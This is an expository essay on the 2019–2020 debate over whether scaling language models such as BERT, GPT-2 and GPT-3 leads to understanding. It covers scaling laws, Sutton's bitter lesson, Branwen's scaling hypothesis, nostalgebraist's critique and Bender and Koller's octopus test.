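# Skepticism about scaling language models in academic NLP, 2019 to 2020

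## What language models could do in 2019 and 2020

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that gets computers to work with human language, such as by translating, summarizing or searching text or answering questions. One of its tools is the language model, which learns to predict text, usually the next word or a hidden word. From late 2018 to mid-2020, Google and OpenAI, an artificial intelligence (AI) company in San Francisco, built a series of language models, each much larger than the last and able to do things the last could not. Some people inferred that still larger models would come to understand language, but many linguists, cognitive scientists and NLP researchers thought they would not.

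### Academic NLP and the industrial labs

NLP dates to the 1940s and has always mixed engineering with science. Academic researchers in the field work in computer science and linguistics departments, and a few hold posts in both. Their top conference is the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). In a typical project around 2019, researchers chose one task, such as summarizing news, and tried to beat earlier systems on a benchmark, a standard test with a shared dataset and often a public ranking. A doctoral student could spend five years on such work.

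Most of the people who made language models larger worked outside academic NLP. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former NLP researchers for a 2025 oral history. One of them, Sam Bowman, who taught at New York University during this period and later joined the AI company Anthropic, recalled that the industry groups behind the early work on scale had "never been that closely engaged with academic NLP" and that academic researchers saw them as outsiders. Google had closer ties to academics than OpenAI did. It held workshops for them and released the code for its models, which university groups immediately began building on.

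### Predicting the next word

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, 2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, reports that he typed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" into OpenAI's GPT-2 and the model continued with "Greek".

A language model predicts the next word by computing a probability for every item in its vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 items, called tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Nobody needs to label the training data, because the human-written text already contains the true next word. During training, the program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. A probability of one half gives a penalty of one bit, and a probability of one eighth gives three bits. The program then changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside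 the neural network, to shrink the penalty slightly, and repeats this over billions of words. To write text, the trained model picks a likely word, adds it to the input and predicts again.

GPT-2 can connect Athens with Greece and the Greek language, though no one programmed in these facts or gave it a table of countries and languages. Whatever lets it make this connection is somewhere in its parameters, because the connection helped it predict other sentences during training.

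Pretraining is training on a large body of unlabelled text before any training for a particular task. In 2018 and 2019 the usual second stage was fine-tuning, in which researchers changed the model's parameters by training it further on thousands or hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. Few-shot prompting skips fine-tuning and leaves the parameters unchanged. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) give the model a handful of worked examples as part of its input, such as several English sentences each followed by its French translation, then add one more English sentence and let the model continue the text. The method is "one-shot" with one example and "zero-shot" with only an instruction.

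All the models below are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, 2017) introduced this type of neural network for machine translation. The recurrent networks that dominated before it read a sentence one word at a time and passed a running summary along, so information from an early word had to survive every step before a later word could use it. A transformer links the two words directly, through an operation called attention. For each word, it computes how relevant the other words in the passage are, turns those relevances into weights that add up to one, and forms a new representation of the word as the weighted sum of the others' contributions. A transformer stacks many layers of attention. Training can process all the words in a passage at once, which suits graphics processors well. Vaswani and colleagues trained their best translation model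 in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. That speed is a large part of why it was practical to build much larger models later.

### BERT

Google's BERT appeared in October 2018. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15 percent of the tokens in a text and trained the model to recover them from the words on both sides, whereas GPT-2 predicts the next word from the words before it. In "I grew up in ___. I speak fluent Greek", the clue comes after the gap, so a model that uses only the preceding words would miss it. BERT was also trained to predict whether one sentence followed another in the original text. It was trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, 3.3 billion words in all, and the larger of its two main versions had 340 million parameters.

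Fine-tuning BERT for a new task meant adding one small output layer and training for at most an hour on a single specialized Google processor. Devlin and colleagues used this method to set records on eleven tasks, most of which had previously required specially designed models. On SQuAD 1.1, where a system reads a Wikipedia passage and marks the words that answer a question, a combination of seven BERT models with extra training on another question set scored 93.2, compared with 91.2 for people. On a harder version of the test, where some questions have no answer in the passage, BERT scored 83.1 and people scored 89.5.

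Devlin and colleagues also trained BERT in several sizes. Accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another rose from 77.9 percent with three layers to 86.6 percent with twenty-four. On a paraphrase test, it rose from 79.8 to 87.8 percent. This second gain was more surprising because the test had only 3,600 labelled training examples, and one might have expected a big network to do badly with so few.

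BERT could fill in missing words, classify sentences and locate answers in a passage, but it was not designed to generate paragraphs. Each task still needed its own labelled data and its own fine-tuned copy of the model.

### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released it in stages. It had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the first GPT, from 2018. Radford, Wu and colleagues trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text (*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, 2019). The text came from about eight million web pages linked in Reddit posts that other users had upvoted.

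GPT-2's visible novelty was its ability to write. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), its samples stayed coherent over a page or more. A good one usually took a few tries, and even on much-discussed topics such as Brexit only about half were reasonable. The model also repeated itself, changed the subject for no reason and sometimes described fires burning under water. When Marcus replaced Athens in a prompt with five smaller places, only one of the model's answers named the expected language. Among the wrong answers, someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English and someone from Mykonos spoke fluent Creole.

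Researchers cared more about a less visible novelty, which was that GPT-2 attempted tasks nobody had trained it for. To get a summary, Radford and colleagues put "TL;DR:" after a news article and let the model continue. The results looked like summaries but scored barely above three sentences picked at random from the article. In translation from French, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on the standard scale, against 33.5 for the best system that had also learned without paired translations. The team was surprised that it could translate at all, because they had deliberately filtered non-English pages out of the training data and only ten megabytes of French had slipped through. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly, while systems that looked up documents got 30 to 50 percent right. Radford and colleagues called this performance "far from use-able" in practice.

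Larger models did better. The smallest, with 117 million parameters, answered at most 1% of factual questions correctly. A reader in 2019 could take these figures as evidence that the system was weak or that performance would keep improving with size.

### GPT-3

Other groups soon built larger models, with 8, 11 and then 17 billion parameters. GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in May 2020, had 175 billion. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, and it differed mainly in scale, with over a hundred times as many parameters and training data that included 570 gigabytes of filtered web text, plus books and Wikipedia.

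The two OpenAI teams ran some of the same tests, which allows a rough comparison. The scores are out of 100.

| Test | Task | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Supply the last word of a passage | 63.2 | 76.2 | 86.4 |
| CoQA | Answer a series of questions about a document | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions without looking anything up | 4.1 | 14.6 | 29.9 |

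Radford and colleagues had already tried few-shot prompting with GPT-2, putting example questions and translations into its input, but the method worked better with GPT-3 in 2020. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes the ability to pick up a task from a few examples or none as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. On the TriviaQA quiz, GPT-3 with examples scored 71.2 percent and beat a fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents.

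Some abilities improved sharply at the largest size. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers without error and three-digit numbers correctly 80 percent of the time. The next largest model that Brown and colleagues trained, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right about half the time and three-digit sums less than a tenth of the time. Memorization does not explain this well. The team searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating.

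GPT-3 could also use a new word after being given its definition. Given the definition of "to screeg", an invented verb for swinging a sword at something, it wrote a sentence that began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes". It could also write short news articles that people could hardly tell from real ones. In a test with about 80 participants, they judged correctly 52 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

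GPT-3 had weaknesses that are hard to reconcile with its other results. It did little better than chance at deciding whether a word had the same sense in two sentences, and it could not spell words backwards. Brown and colleagues noticed that it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge. A bug had also left some test material in its training text, but most results hardly changed when the team rescored the tests without the suspect items.

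In June 2020, OpenAI opened a private trial of a "text in, text out" service that let approved outsiders type a prompt and get a continuation from the model (OpenAI, 2020). The model stayed on the company's computers, whereas BERT had been a free download. Several researchers later recalled the contrast with some bitterness.

### Three claims about larger models

People drew at least three different predictions from this run of models, and arguments about scale often slid from one to another:

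1. Larger models will score better on tests.
2. Larger models will understand language.
3. Larger models will become generally intelligent, that is, able to do roughly the whole range of things a human mind can do.

The developers of BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 each found that larger versions of their model did better on most tests. Other OpenAI researchers had fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a model's error from its size, data and computation. Several participants in a workshop on GPT-3 expected the trend to continue well beyond that model, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). However, Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, warned that a fine-tuned model with a human-level score may be worse at the underlying task than the score suggests.

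Whether a model understands depends on what "understand" means, and the two sides often argued about different things. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told *The New Yorker* in 2019 that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one part of comprehension. Shakespeare's audience did not expect him to compare his beloved to a summer's day, but they understood him anyway. Sutskever, however, was describing perfect prediction, which no model had come near, so GPT-2's mistake about Hamburg is good evidence about GPT-2 but rather poor evidence about what a perfect predictor would understand. People could also be impressed by a model without believing that it understood, as the headline of one magazine article from the summer of 2020 shows: *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and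 completely mindless*.

General intelligence requires more than understanding language. A system might understand every sentence it is given and still be unable to plan a project or use a tool. Brown and colleagues did not claim that GPT-3's method would produce general intelligence, and wrote that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits". They suggested adding images, learning from human judgments, or training by reward.

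The writer Gwern Branwen set out the boldest position, the strong scaling hypothesis, in a 2020 essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*. According to this hypothesis, simple networks will become generally intelligent without new basic ideas if they are made much larger and trained on much more data. Once someone has found a design that scales, such as the transformer, more sophisticated behaviour should emerge because it is the easiest way for the network to do well on many varied problems. Branwen thought that OpenAI's leading researchers believed this and that almost no other lab did.

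Branwen attributed the weak scaling hypothesis to DeepMind, Google's sister lab in London. The hypothesis holds that general intelligence requires a lot of computation, but that researchers must still find the right algorithms. They have to invent the parts of a mind, such as memory, exploration and planning, one by one, and each part will need a great deal of computing power. This is Branwen's reading of DeepMind, not the lab's own statement, but the distinction is useful whoever held which view. Someone who held the weak hypothesis could be confident about AI and big computers, expect GPT-3's successor to beat it on every test in the table above, and still think that a larger text predictor would at best be one of the parts of a mind.

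## The case for scale

Even before BERT and GPT-2, people who expected more from larger models had measurements to support them. By mid-2020, they also had an argument that a program must understand a text to predict it well enough. The measurements implied that prediction would keep improving, and the argument implied that the improvement would eventually amount to understanding.

### Error curves before GPT-2

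Researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, ran one of the first large studies of how neural networks improve with more data. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The researchers trained networks on a small slice of each dataset, roughly doubling its size each time. For each slice, they looked for the model size that worked best and measured its error on examples outside the training data. The project took roughly fifty years of graphics-processor time, spread over many machines.

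In all four areas the error followed a power law, so multiplying the amount of data by a given factor always multiplied the error by the same fraction. In image classification, for instance, ten times as many pictures roughly halved the share that the network mislabelled, and another tenfold increase would roughly halve it again. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so it is easy to extend the line to estimate the error with a larger dataset.

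Hestness and colleagues found that error fell more slowly with added data in language modeling than in the other tasks they studied. Ten times as much text lowered the error of a word-level language model by only about 14 percent, and at that rate halving the error would take nearly 40,000 times as much text. They concluded that language models would need "significantly more data to significantly improve accuracy".

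Hestness and colleagues also found that the design of the network mattered less than one might expect. Two quite different kinds of recurrent network improved with more data at almost exactly the same rate. A better design moved the whole line down but did not make it steeper, so its advantage stayed the same size however much data they added. They hoped someone would find a way to make the line steeper, which they thought would bring immense gains for language, but nothing they tried did so.

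They expected every such line to flatten out eventually, because some error is unavoidable. For example, nobody can be certain of the next word in a stranger's letter. None of their four tasks had reached that point, but their word-level models had learned from at most 40 percent of a billion-word dataset, far less text than GPT-3 was trained on.

### The bitter lesson

In March 2019, a month after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), made a historical argument for relying on computation. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed. That is nearly true over a project of a few years, and the obvious way to improve results in that time is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But computation keeps getting cheaper, and over a longer period, methods that can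 use more of it overtake those that rely on human knowledge.

Sutton's examples come from seventy years of research. Many computer-chess researchers had tried to encode how people understand the game, and were dismayed when a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Building in knowledge helps at first, Sutton wrote, but in the long run it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress". He argued that researchers should build in only general methods for finding things out, above all search and learning.

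This message was uncomfortable for anyone who hoped to improve language systems with linguistics. But Sutton did not discuss language models, and the past successes of computation do not show whether a particular method, such as next-word prediction, will benefit next.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that human ingenuity had moved to other parts of the work. The standard image-labelling networks of the time succeeded partly because engineers had built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. They did worse where similar knowledge was missing. One network classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no driver would make, because drivers know that stop signs are red. If the solution is more labelled pictures, the people who label them are still supplying the knowledge. Brooks also thought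 researchers should count the full cost of a method, including electricity. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and many networks were already too expensive for university departments to train.

Brooks's point about labels has less force against language models, because next-word prediction doesn't need labels. His point about design is harder to dismiss. In a July 2020 blog post, *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson*, Beren (2020) applied it to language, arguing that simple recurrent networks do far worse than transformers even with much more computation and data, so someone had to invent the transformer before it was worth building a very large one. The strong scaling hypothesis allows for this, because it starts from a design that scales. But if one invention was necessary, others might be too, which is roughly what the weak hypothesis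 predicts.

Max Welling, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, objected that Sutton had left out the role of data. Clark (2019), who summarized the reply in a newsletter, quotes Welling as calling the bias-variance tradeoff the most fundamental lesson of machine learning. A model with few built-in assumptions can learn almost any pattern, including accidental ones, and it takes a lot of data to distinguish those from real patterns. Built-in assumptions reduce the data needed but do harm if they are wrong. On this view, Sutton's advice is good where data is plentiful, as English web text was in 2019, and poor where it is scarce.

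Language models learn from text that people wrote, and Sutton later wondered whether they fit the lesson. In a 2025 interview that Rogers (2026) quotes, he agreed that they use massive computation but added that "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge".

### The scaling laws of 2020

Neither Sutton nor the critics quantified how much better a larger language model would be. OpenAI researchers did so in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). They trained many transformers on web text of the kind used for GPT-2 and measured the loss, the average penalty per token on text held back from training. They varied the number of parameters, the amount of data and computation, and found that the loss fell as a power law in each, as long as the other two were not limiting the model.

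| What they varied | Range | Change in loss when it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | about 5% lower |
| Training data | 22 million to 23 billion tokens | about 6% lower |
| Computation | a factor of about 100 million | about 3% lower |

The parameter counts leave out the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers, because the trend is much cleaner without it.

The shape of the network made little difference. With the number of parameters held roughly constant, a model with six wide layers came within 3 percent of one with forty-eight narrower layers. The type of network did matter, as Beren would argue. The most common kind of recurrent network matched the transformer on words near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones, where there was more earlier text to use. As models trained only on web pages got better at predicting them, they improved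 in parallel on books and Wikipedia, which suggests they had not merely learned the quirks of the pages.

Kaplan and colleagues concluded from these curves that someone with ten times as much computation should make the model about five times larger, use only about twice as much data, and stop training well before the model stops improving. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to models such as GPT-3. In 2022 researchers revised the advice using new measurements, the "Chinchilla" scaling laws. Branwen noted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that developers had trained the existing large models too little for their size.

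#### A worked example

GPT-3 extended the trend by about another factor of a hundred in computation. Brown and colleagues summarized it with this formula:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

In the formula L = 2.57 × C^−0.048, L is the loss and C is the computation used in training, measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a day of computation at a million billion operations per second. GPT-3 used about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a loss of about 1.73. With a thousand times more computation, C is 3.64 million and the loss is about 1.24.

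These losses are in nats, units based on natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. At a loss of 1.73, the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five or six equally likely tokens, and at 1.24, among three or four. A thousand times more computation would lower the loss by 28 percent, and halving the loss would take almost two million times more. One can be encouraged by how regular the improvement is or discouraged by how much computation it takes.

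The 1.24 is also an extrapolation into a range where Kaplan and colleagues did not trust their own formulas. Their recipe adds data slowly as computation grows, so the loss predicted from computation eventually falls below the lowest loss their data formula allows for that amount of text. They calculated that this would happen at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a loss of about 1.7, although they thought this could be off by a factor of ten either way. GPT-3 was already close to that point.

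The general trend has nevertheless held up well. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a formula to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The formula had an added constant for the part of text that no model can predict. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still finds approximate power laws for ordinary next-word predictors.

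#### Loss and abilities

These formulas all predict loss, but not what a model will be able to do. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better performance on useful tasks. They compared the improvement in loss to economic growth, which can look smooth from year to year without showing which technologies are behind it. They also had no theory of why the power laws held, which made it hard to know when to rely on the laws.

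Brown and colleagues averaged GPT-3's accuracy over 42 tests and found that it rose steadily with model size, and faster when the prompt included examples. Individual abilities improved less steadily. Three-digit addition improved suddenly without any unusual change in the loss, so even someone who had known in 2019 exactly what GPT-3's loss would be could not have predicted that it would be able to add. GPT-3 also still struggled with some reading comprehension tests and with ANLI, a deliberately difficult test of whether one statement follows from another.

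### Why prediction might require understanding

Sutskever tried to connect loss with ability by claiming that a perfect next-word predictor would in effect understand. Branwen developed the idea in much more detail in *The Scaling Hypothesis* by imagining what a model learns as its loss falls. The figures here are Branwen's rough estimates, in bits per character.

| Loss | What the model can do |
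|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet: it treats every possible character as equally likely |
| 5 | Match how often letters and spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spell words and use punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Tell which words tend to appear near each other |
| 2 | Produce some sentences that make sense |
| 1 to 2 | Sound human for a few sentences |
| 0.7 | Predict text as well as a person |

A language model's early gains in prediction are large and easy, because every sentence is full of letters and spaces. Later gains are small, even when they matter a great deal to a reader. For example, in the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things", a model that has not learned how names relate to gender will write "he" about half the time, and readers will notice. But "he" and "she" differ by a single letter, and most text is not pronouns, so Branwen estimates that getting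 every pronoun right would save less than 0.02 bits per character.

Other mistakes add even less to the average loss, each under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. A model might describe someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, predict that ice cream will melt in a freezer, or lose track of who is deceiving whom at a dinner party. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, though, these mistakes make up most of its remaining errors. It can then predict better only by keeping track of facts, of what causes what, and of what people know and want. Branwen therefore concluded that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

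Branwen used arithmetic to answer the objection that a model could simply memorize its training data. A network can probably store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so memorizing is easier early in training. But the web contains far more sums than that, and as the network is trained on more of them, the general method becomes simpler than memorizing them all. Training favours simple solutions, so at some point the network should switch to the general method.

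GPT-3's addition results fit this account, but addition is one of the most favourable examples, because a short, exact rule covers every case and the web is full of worked answers. No such rule covers what the guests at a dinner party believe about each other. The argument gives a reason for a model to learn about those beliefs, but it does not establish that a network of any particular size, trained on the text that exists, will succeed.

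### Whether lower loss makes a model smarter

Branwen wrote that the argument for text prediction was logically impeccable but had always seemed like a magic trick. Computer scientists already had algorithms that could solve any problem in theory, but some would need a computer bigger than the universe. Text prediction might have had the same problem. The subtle lessons might have been so rare that learning them would take more text than exists. The transformer might have been the wrong design, or a larger model might have used its extra capacity to store more facts without learning to reason.

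GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it was noticeably more capable than GPT-2, at a cost that a company could afford. Branwen described it as having cut GPT-2's loss in half, from 3.3 to 1.73, and asked what another 30 percent would bring. But the GPT-2 figure is in bits and the GPT-3 figure is in nats. In nats, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the reduction was about a quarter. If anything, this helps Branwen's case, because a smaller drop in loss had been enough to produce the new abilities, and the next thousandfold increase in computation was expected to bring another drop of about the same size. Branwen did not know what abilities that drop would bring, and knew of nobody else who did.

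The most important step in the case for scale, from lower loss to greater intelligence, rested mainly on a single comparison between two models. In 2020 nobody had shown that the curve would continue past GPT-3, or that a model trained on affordable computers could reduce the parts of the loss that depend on reasoning. Even a model that did so might not have satisfied people who thought that understanding requires more than prediction.

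The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist went after that comparison. In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the blogger breaks the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

1. More computation and data will keep lowering the loss, without new ideas.
2. The loss could keep falling until only the truly unpredictable part of text remains.
3. A model that had learned every pattern in text would have a large share of all human abilities. To predict a textbook on an advanced area of mathematics perfectly, for example, it would have to be able to write one.
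4. Models get smarter fast enough, as the loss falls, for this to matter in practice.

Nostalgebraist accepts the first three claims and rejects the fourth. If the abilities we care about depend on the last small reduction in loss, the third claim can be true and still have no practical consequences.

The blogger Nostalgebraist thought that few-shot tests could not settle whether GPT-3 was smarter than GPT-2. To do well on one, a model has to identify the task from the prompt and then do it. Larger models get better at both, and people tend to credit the whole improvement to doing the task. Nostalgebraist pointed out that on most of the tests in the GPT-3 paper, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT, a model 500 times smaller. Fine-tuning leaves no doubt about what the task is. If BERT could already do these tasks, GPT-3's scores were weak evidence that size had created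 new abilities.

On this view, most of the progress had come with the smallest of the new models, such as BERT and the smallest GPT-2. Making them larger mainly "de-noised" what they could already do, so that abilities that had appeared occasionally became reliable.

I find the objection convincing about the benchmark scores and less so about everything else.

BERT had usually been trained on more labelled examples than GPT-3's prompts contained, and it could not write an article. Reliability also matters more than the word "de-noised" suggests. A calculator that is nearly always right is a different kind of tool from a useless one that is right one time in ten, even if both have the same circuits. Nostalgebraist also conceded that prompting can fail to reveal what a model has learned, since the model is trained to continue text rather than to give the best answer it can.

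The blogger also predicted that future models would automate routine language work but remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that little would come of their attempts at it. The prediction about reasoning held up poorly. By the spring of 2022, Branwen could point to AI systems that had solved many formalized proofs and even a problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Branwen attributed the promise of such systems to language models combined with search and written-out reasoning. Their success therefore counted against the prediction, but it didn't show that a larger text predictor would have been enough by itself.

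## Bender and Koller: text alone cannot teach meaning

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is. Nostalgebraist, by contrast, accepted that a model could in theory learn everything there is to learn from text, and doubted only that it would learn enough at an affordable scale. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, Koller is a computational linguist at Saarland University in Germany, and NLU stands for natural language understanding.

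### From a Twitter dispute to a conference prize

The argument began in 2018, when a blog post and a reply to it set off a long Twitter discussion, sometimes called the Semantics Megathread. Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) recounts this history and is one of the most careful essays on the dispute. Google also released BERT in 2018. In lecture slides, Bender (2024) recalls repeated claims that BERT and similar models understood language, then "interminable Twitter arguments", and finally her paper with Koller.

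Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020 at the annual ACL meeting, where it won the prize for best paper on the conference theme, taking stock of the field. GPT-3 had been announced about six weeks earlier, but they had written about BERT and GPT-2.

Bender and Koller objected to claims made by researchers as well as the press. Devlin and colleagues had described training BERT to be "a model that understands sentence relationships", and a Google blog post credited BERT with understanding the intent behind a search. Bender and Koller wrote that these statements were "gross overclaims" if the writers meant anything like human understanding, and that the writers should have defined the term if they meant something technical. They did accept evidence that BERT had learned a good deal of grammar, such as which verb form goes with which subject, and they thought large language models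 might well end up as components of a system that did understand.

### Form, intent and conventional meaning

Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. Meaning is the relation between a form and the communicative intent that someone uses it to convey. Bender and Koller write this relation as

M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions in a language, I is the set of communicative intents, and E × I is the set of all possible pairings of an expression with an intent. M is the subset of those pairs (e, i) in which people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. The intent may be to pass on information, to get someone to open a window or just to be sociable. It concerns something outside language, although that can be as abstract as a bank account or an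 imaginary world.

One expression can serve many intents. "It's cold in here" may be a complaint, a request to shut the window or a warning about the pipes. The part that stays the same across all these uses is the conventional meaning, and a second relation pairs expressions with conventional meanings, the set S:

C ⊆ E × S

A speaker chooses words whose conventional meaning suits their intent. The listener recovers that meaning, then uses the situation and guesses about the speaker's mind to work out the intent. In one of the paper's examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera. The listener has to know who Napoleon was and also realize that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat. Bender and Koller don't commit to a particular theory of conventional meaning. They assume only that it has an interpretation, for example a way to check whether a sentence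 is true of some model of the world. Conventional meaning therefore also connects language to something outside language.

Bender and Koller argue that text supplies expressions but not the intents or conventional meanings paired with them. A learner who sees only one side of every pair cannot find out which pairs are right. They compare this to an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone who knows no Chinese tries to learn it from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unknown words. Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. Grounding means connecting words to things outside text, through perception, action or social interaction.

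### The octopus test

The paper is best known for a story. A and B, who both speak English, are stranded on separate uninhabited islands, where they find telegraphs joined by an underwater cable and start sending each other messages. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. He knows no English and cannot see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time he can predict B's replies very accurately. One day he gets lonely, cuts the cable and answers A himself, pretending to be B.

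At first O does well, because A and B have mostly exchanged trivial news to pass the evenings. Such messages serve a social purpose, so O only has to produce something coherent that sounds like B.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so he cannot try the design, even if he has materials on the sea floor. He may notice that these words appear in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and that B used to answer messages about ropes and nails with "Cool idea, great job!", so he sends that reply. A may well be satisfied, but only because she assumes a person wrote the reply and supplies its meaning herself.

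Finally, a bear attacks A. She grabs some sticks and begs B to tell her how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she is talking about. Bender and Koller write that he would be found out at this point if the bear hadn't eaten A first. They also gave GPT-2 the emergency as a prompt, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!"

The bear attack is a muddled test because, as Bender and Koller note, A's request calls for reasoning and creative thinking as well as matching words to things. Most people who know what bears and sticks are could not help A either, a point that Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, credits to Sahlgren and Carlsson. Gubelmann adds two more islanders, C and D, who are world-class bear fighters and talk about nothing else. If O had listened to them for long enough, he could give A good advice without ever having seen a stick. On this account,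 O fails in the original story because he has overheard too little about bears, and more text would fix that.

The catapult is harder to deal with this way, because A has just invented it and nobody can have discussed it before. Still, O might have overheard years of talk about ropes that snapped, weights that were too heavy and things that landed in the wrong place, and a clever enough listener might combine these into a useful comment on a new machine. The story does not establish whether O could do this. It makes it easy to assume that O matches whole messages to similar earlier ones, but a good pattern-finder might do other things as well.

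### Java code and unpaired photographs

Two further thought experiments do not require creativity. In one, a language model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub but never sees a compiler or any program's inputs and outputs. The model must then say what a given program will print. Bender and Koller treat the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, so understanding a program means being able to run it.

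In the other, a model learns from English text and a huge collection of photographs, but nothing links any sentence to any picture. The examiner shows it a photograph and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. The model has seen plenty of language and something of the world, and lacks only the pairing between them, which is what M and C consist of.

Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and agree that setting them would be unfair. They use this unfairness to show what the training data leave out. Someone who knows Java can run Java code, and someone who knows English can answer a question about a picture, but nothing in the model's training shows it how to do either.

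Bender and Koller also address a common reply, that children learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television shows did not learn German from them. Infants growing up with English learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from Mandarin television. Toddlers learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a voice behind a screen. These studies are good evidence that children need other people, but weaker evidence about whether form alone can teach meaning, because television pairs speech with pictures, so the children who watched it had some grounding and still didn't learn. The studies also concern how children learn, and a machine might learn differently. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, made this reply to a different critic in a 2023 interview,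 Luohan Academy's *Chris Potts*, saying that nobody had shown that the end state could not be the same.

### A claim about data and a claim about behaviour

Readers of the paper often conflate two of its claims. The first, about data, is that form does not contain the signal a learner would need to learn meaning. If that is right, scale is irrelevant. The octopus would not learn meaning no matter how long he listened, and the scaling laws of 2020, however reliable, only describe how well a model predicts form. The second, about behaviour, is that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", even one conducted entirely in text.

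Someone could deny that a system understands language while accepting that it could answer perfectly. The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rule books, so well that nobody outside the room can tell. Searle assumed the perfect performance and denied that there was any understanding behind it. Bender and Koller argue that a learner could not reach such a performance from form alone, because people talk about the world they live in, and sooner or later a reply will depend on something about that world which the learner has missed.

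Bender and Koller agree with Branwen that a system without understanding will eventually predict the wrong thing. Branwen concludes that a model trained hard enough to predict will come to understand, while Bender and Koller conclude that a model limited to text will never predict well enough. They disagree about how much anyone can learn about the world from what people write about it.

Bender and Koller argue that more text would not help the octopus, O, because people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorize "infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". This argument assumes that O can only memorize. In Branwen's example of addition, a network instead finds a general method because there are too many cases to store.

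Michael reports that, in the online chat for the paper, Koller agreed with a summary saying that some test will always distinguish a system that has learned meaning from one that has learned only form. Koller added that "unrestricted communication" would eventually expose the second kind. Michael points out that this is a weak claim about behaviour because it does not specify which test or how long the conversation must last, so no number of passed tests can refute it. Bender wrote in the same chat that the point was what the octopus's input lacks, and not really whether he could fool A.

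The paper makes one prediction that is easy to check, and it was wrong, at least for arithmetic. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", it gave answers such as seven, six and ten. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". By the time they presented the paper, GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers. Few-shot prompting does not train a model, so GPT-3 must have acquired whatever let it add by predicting text.

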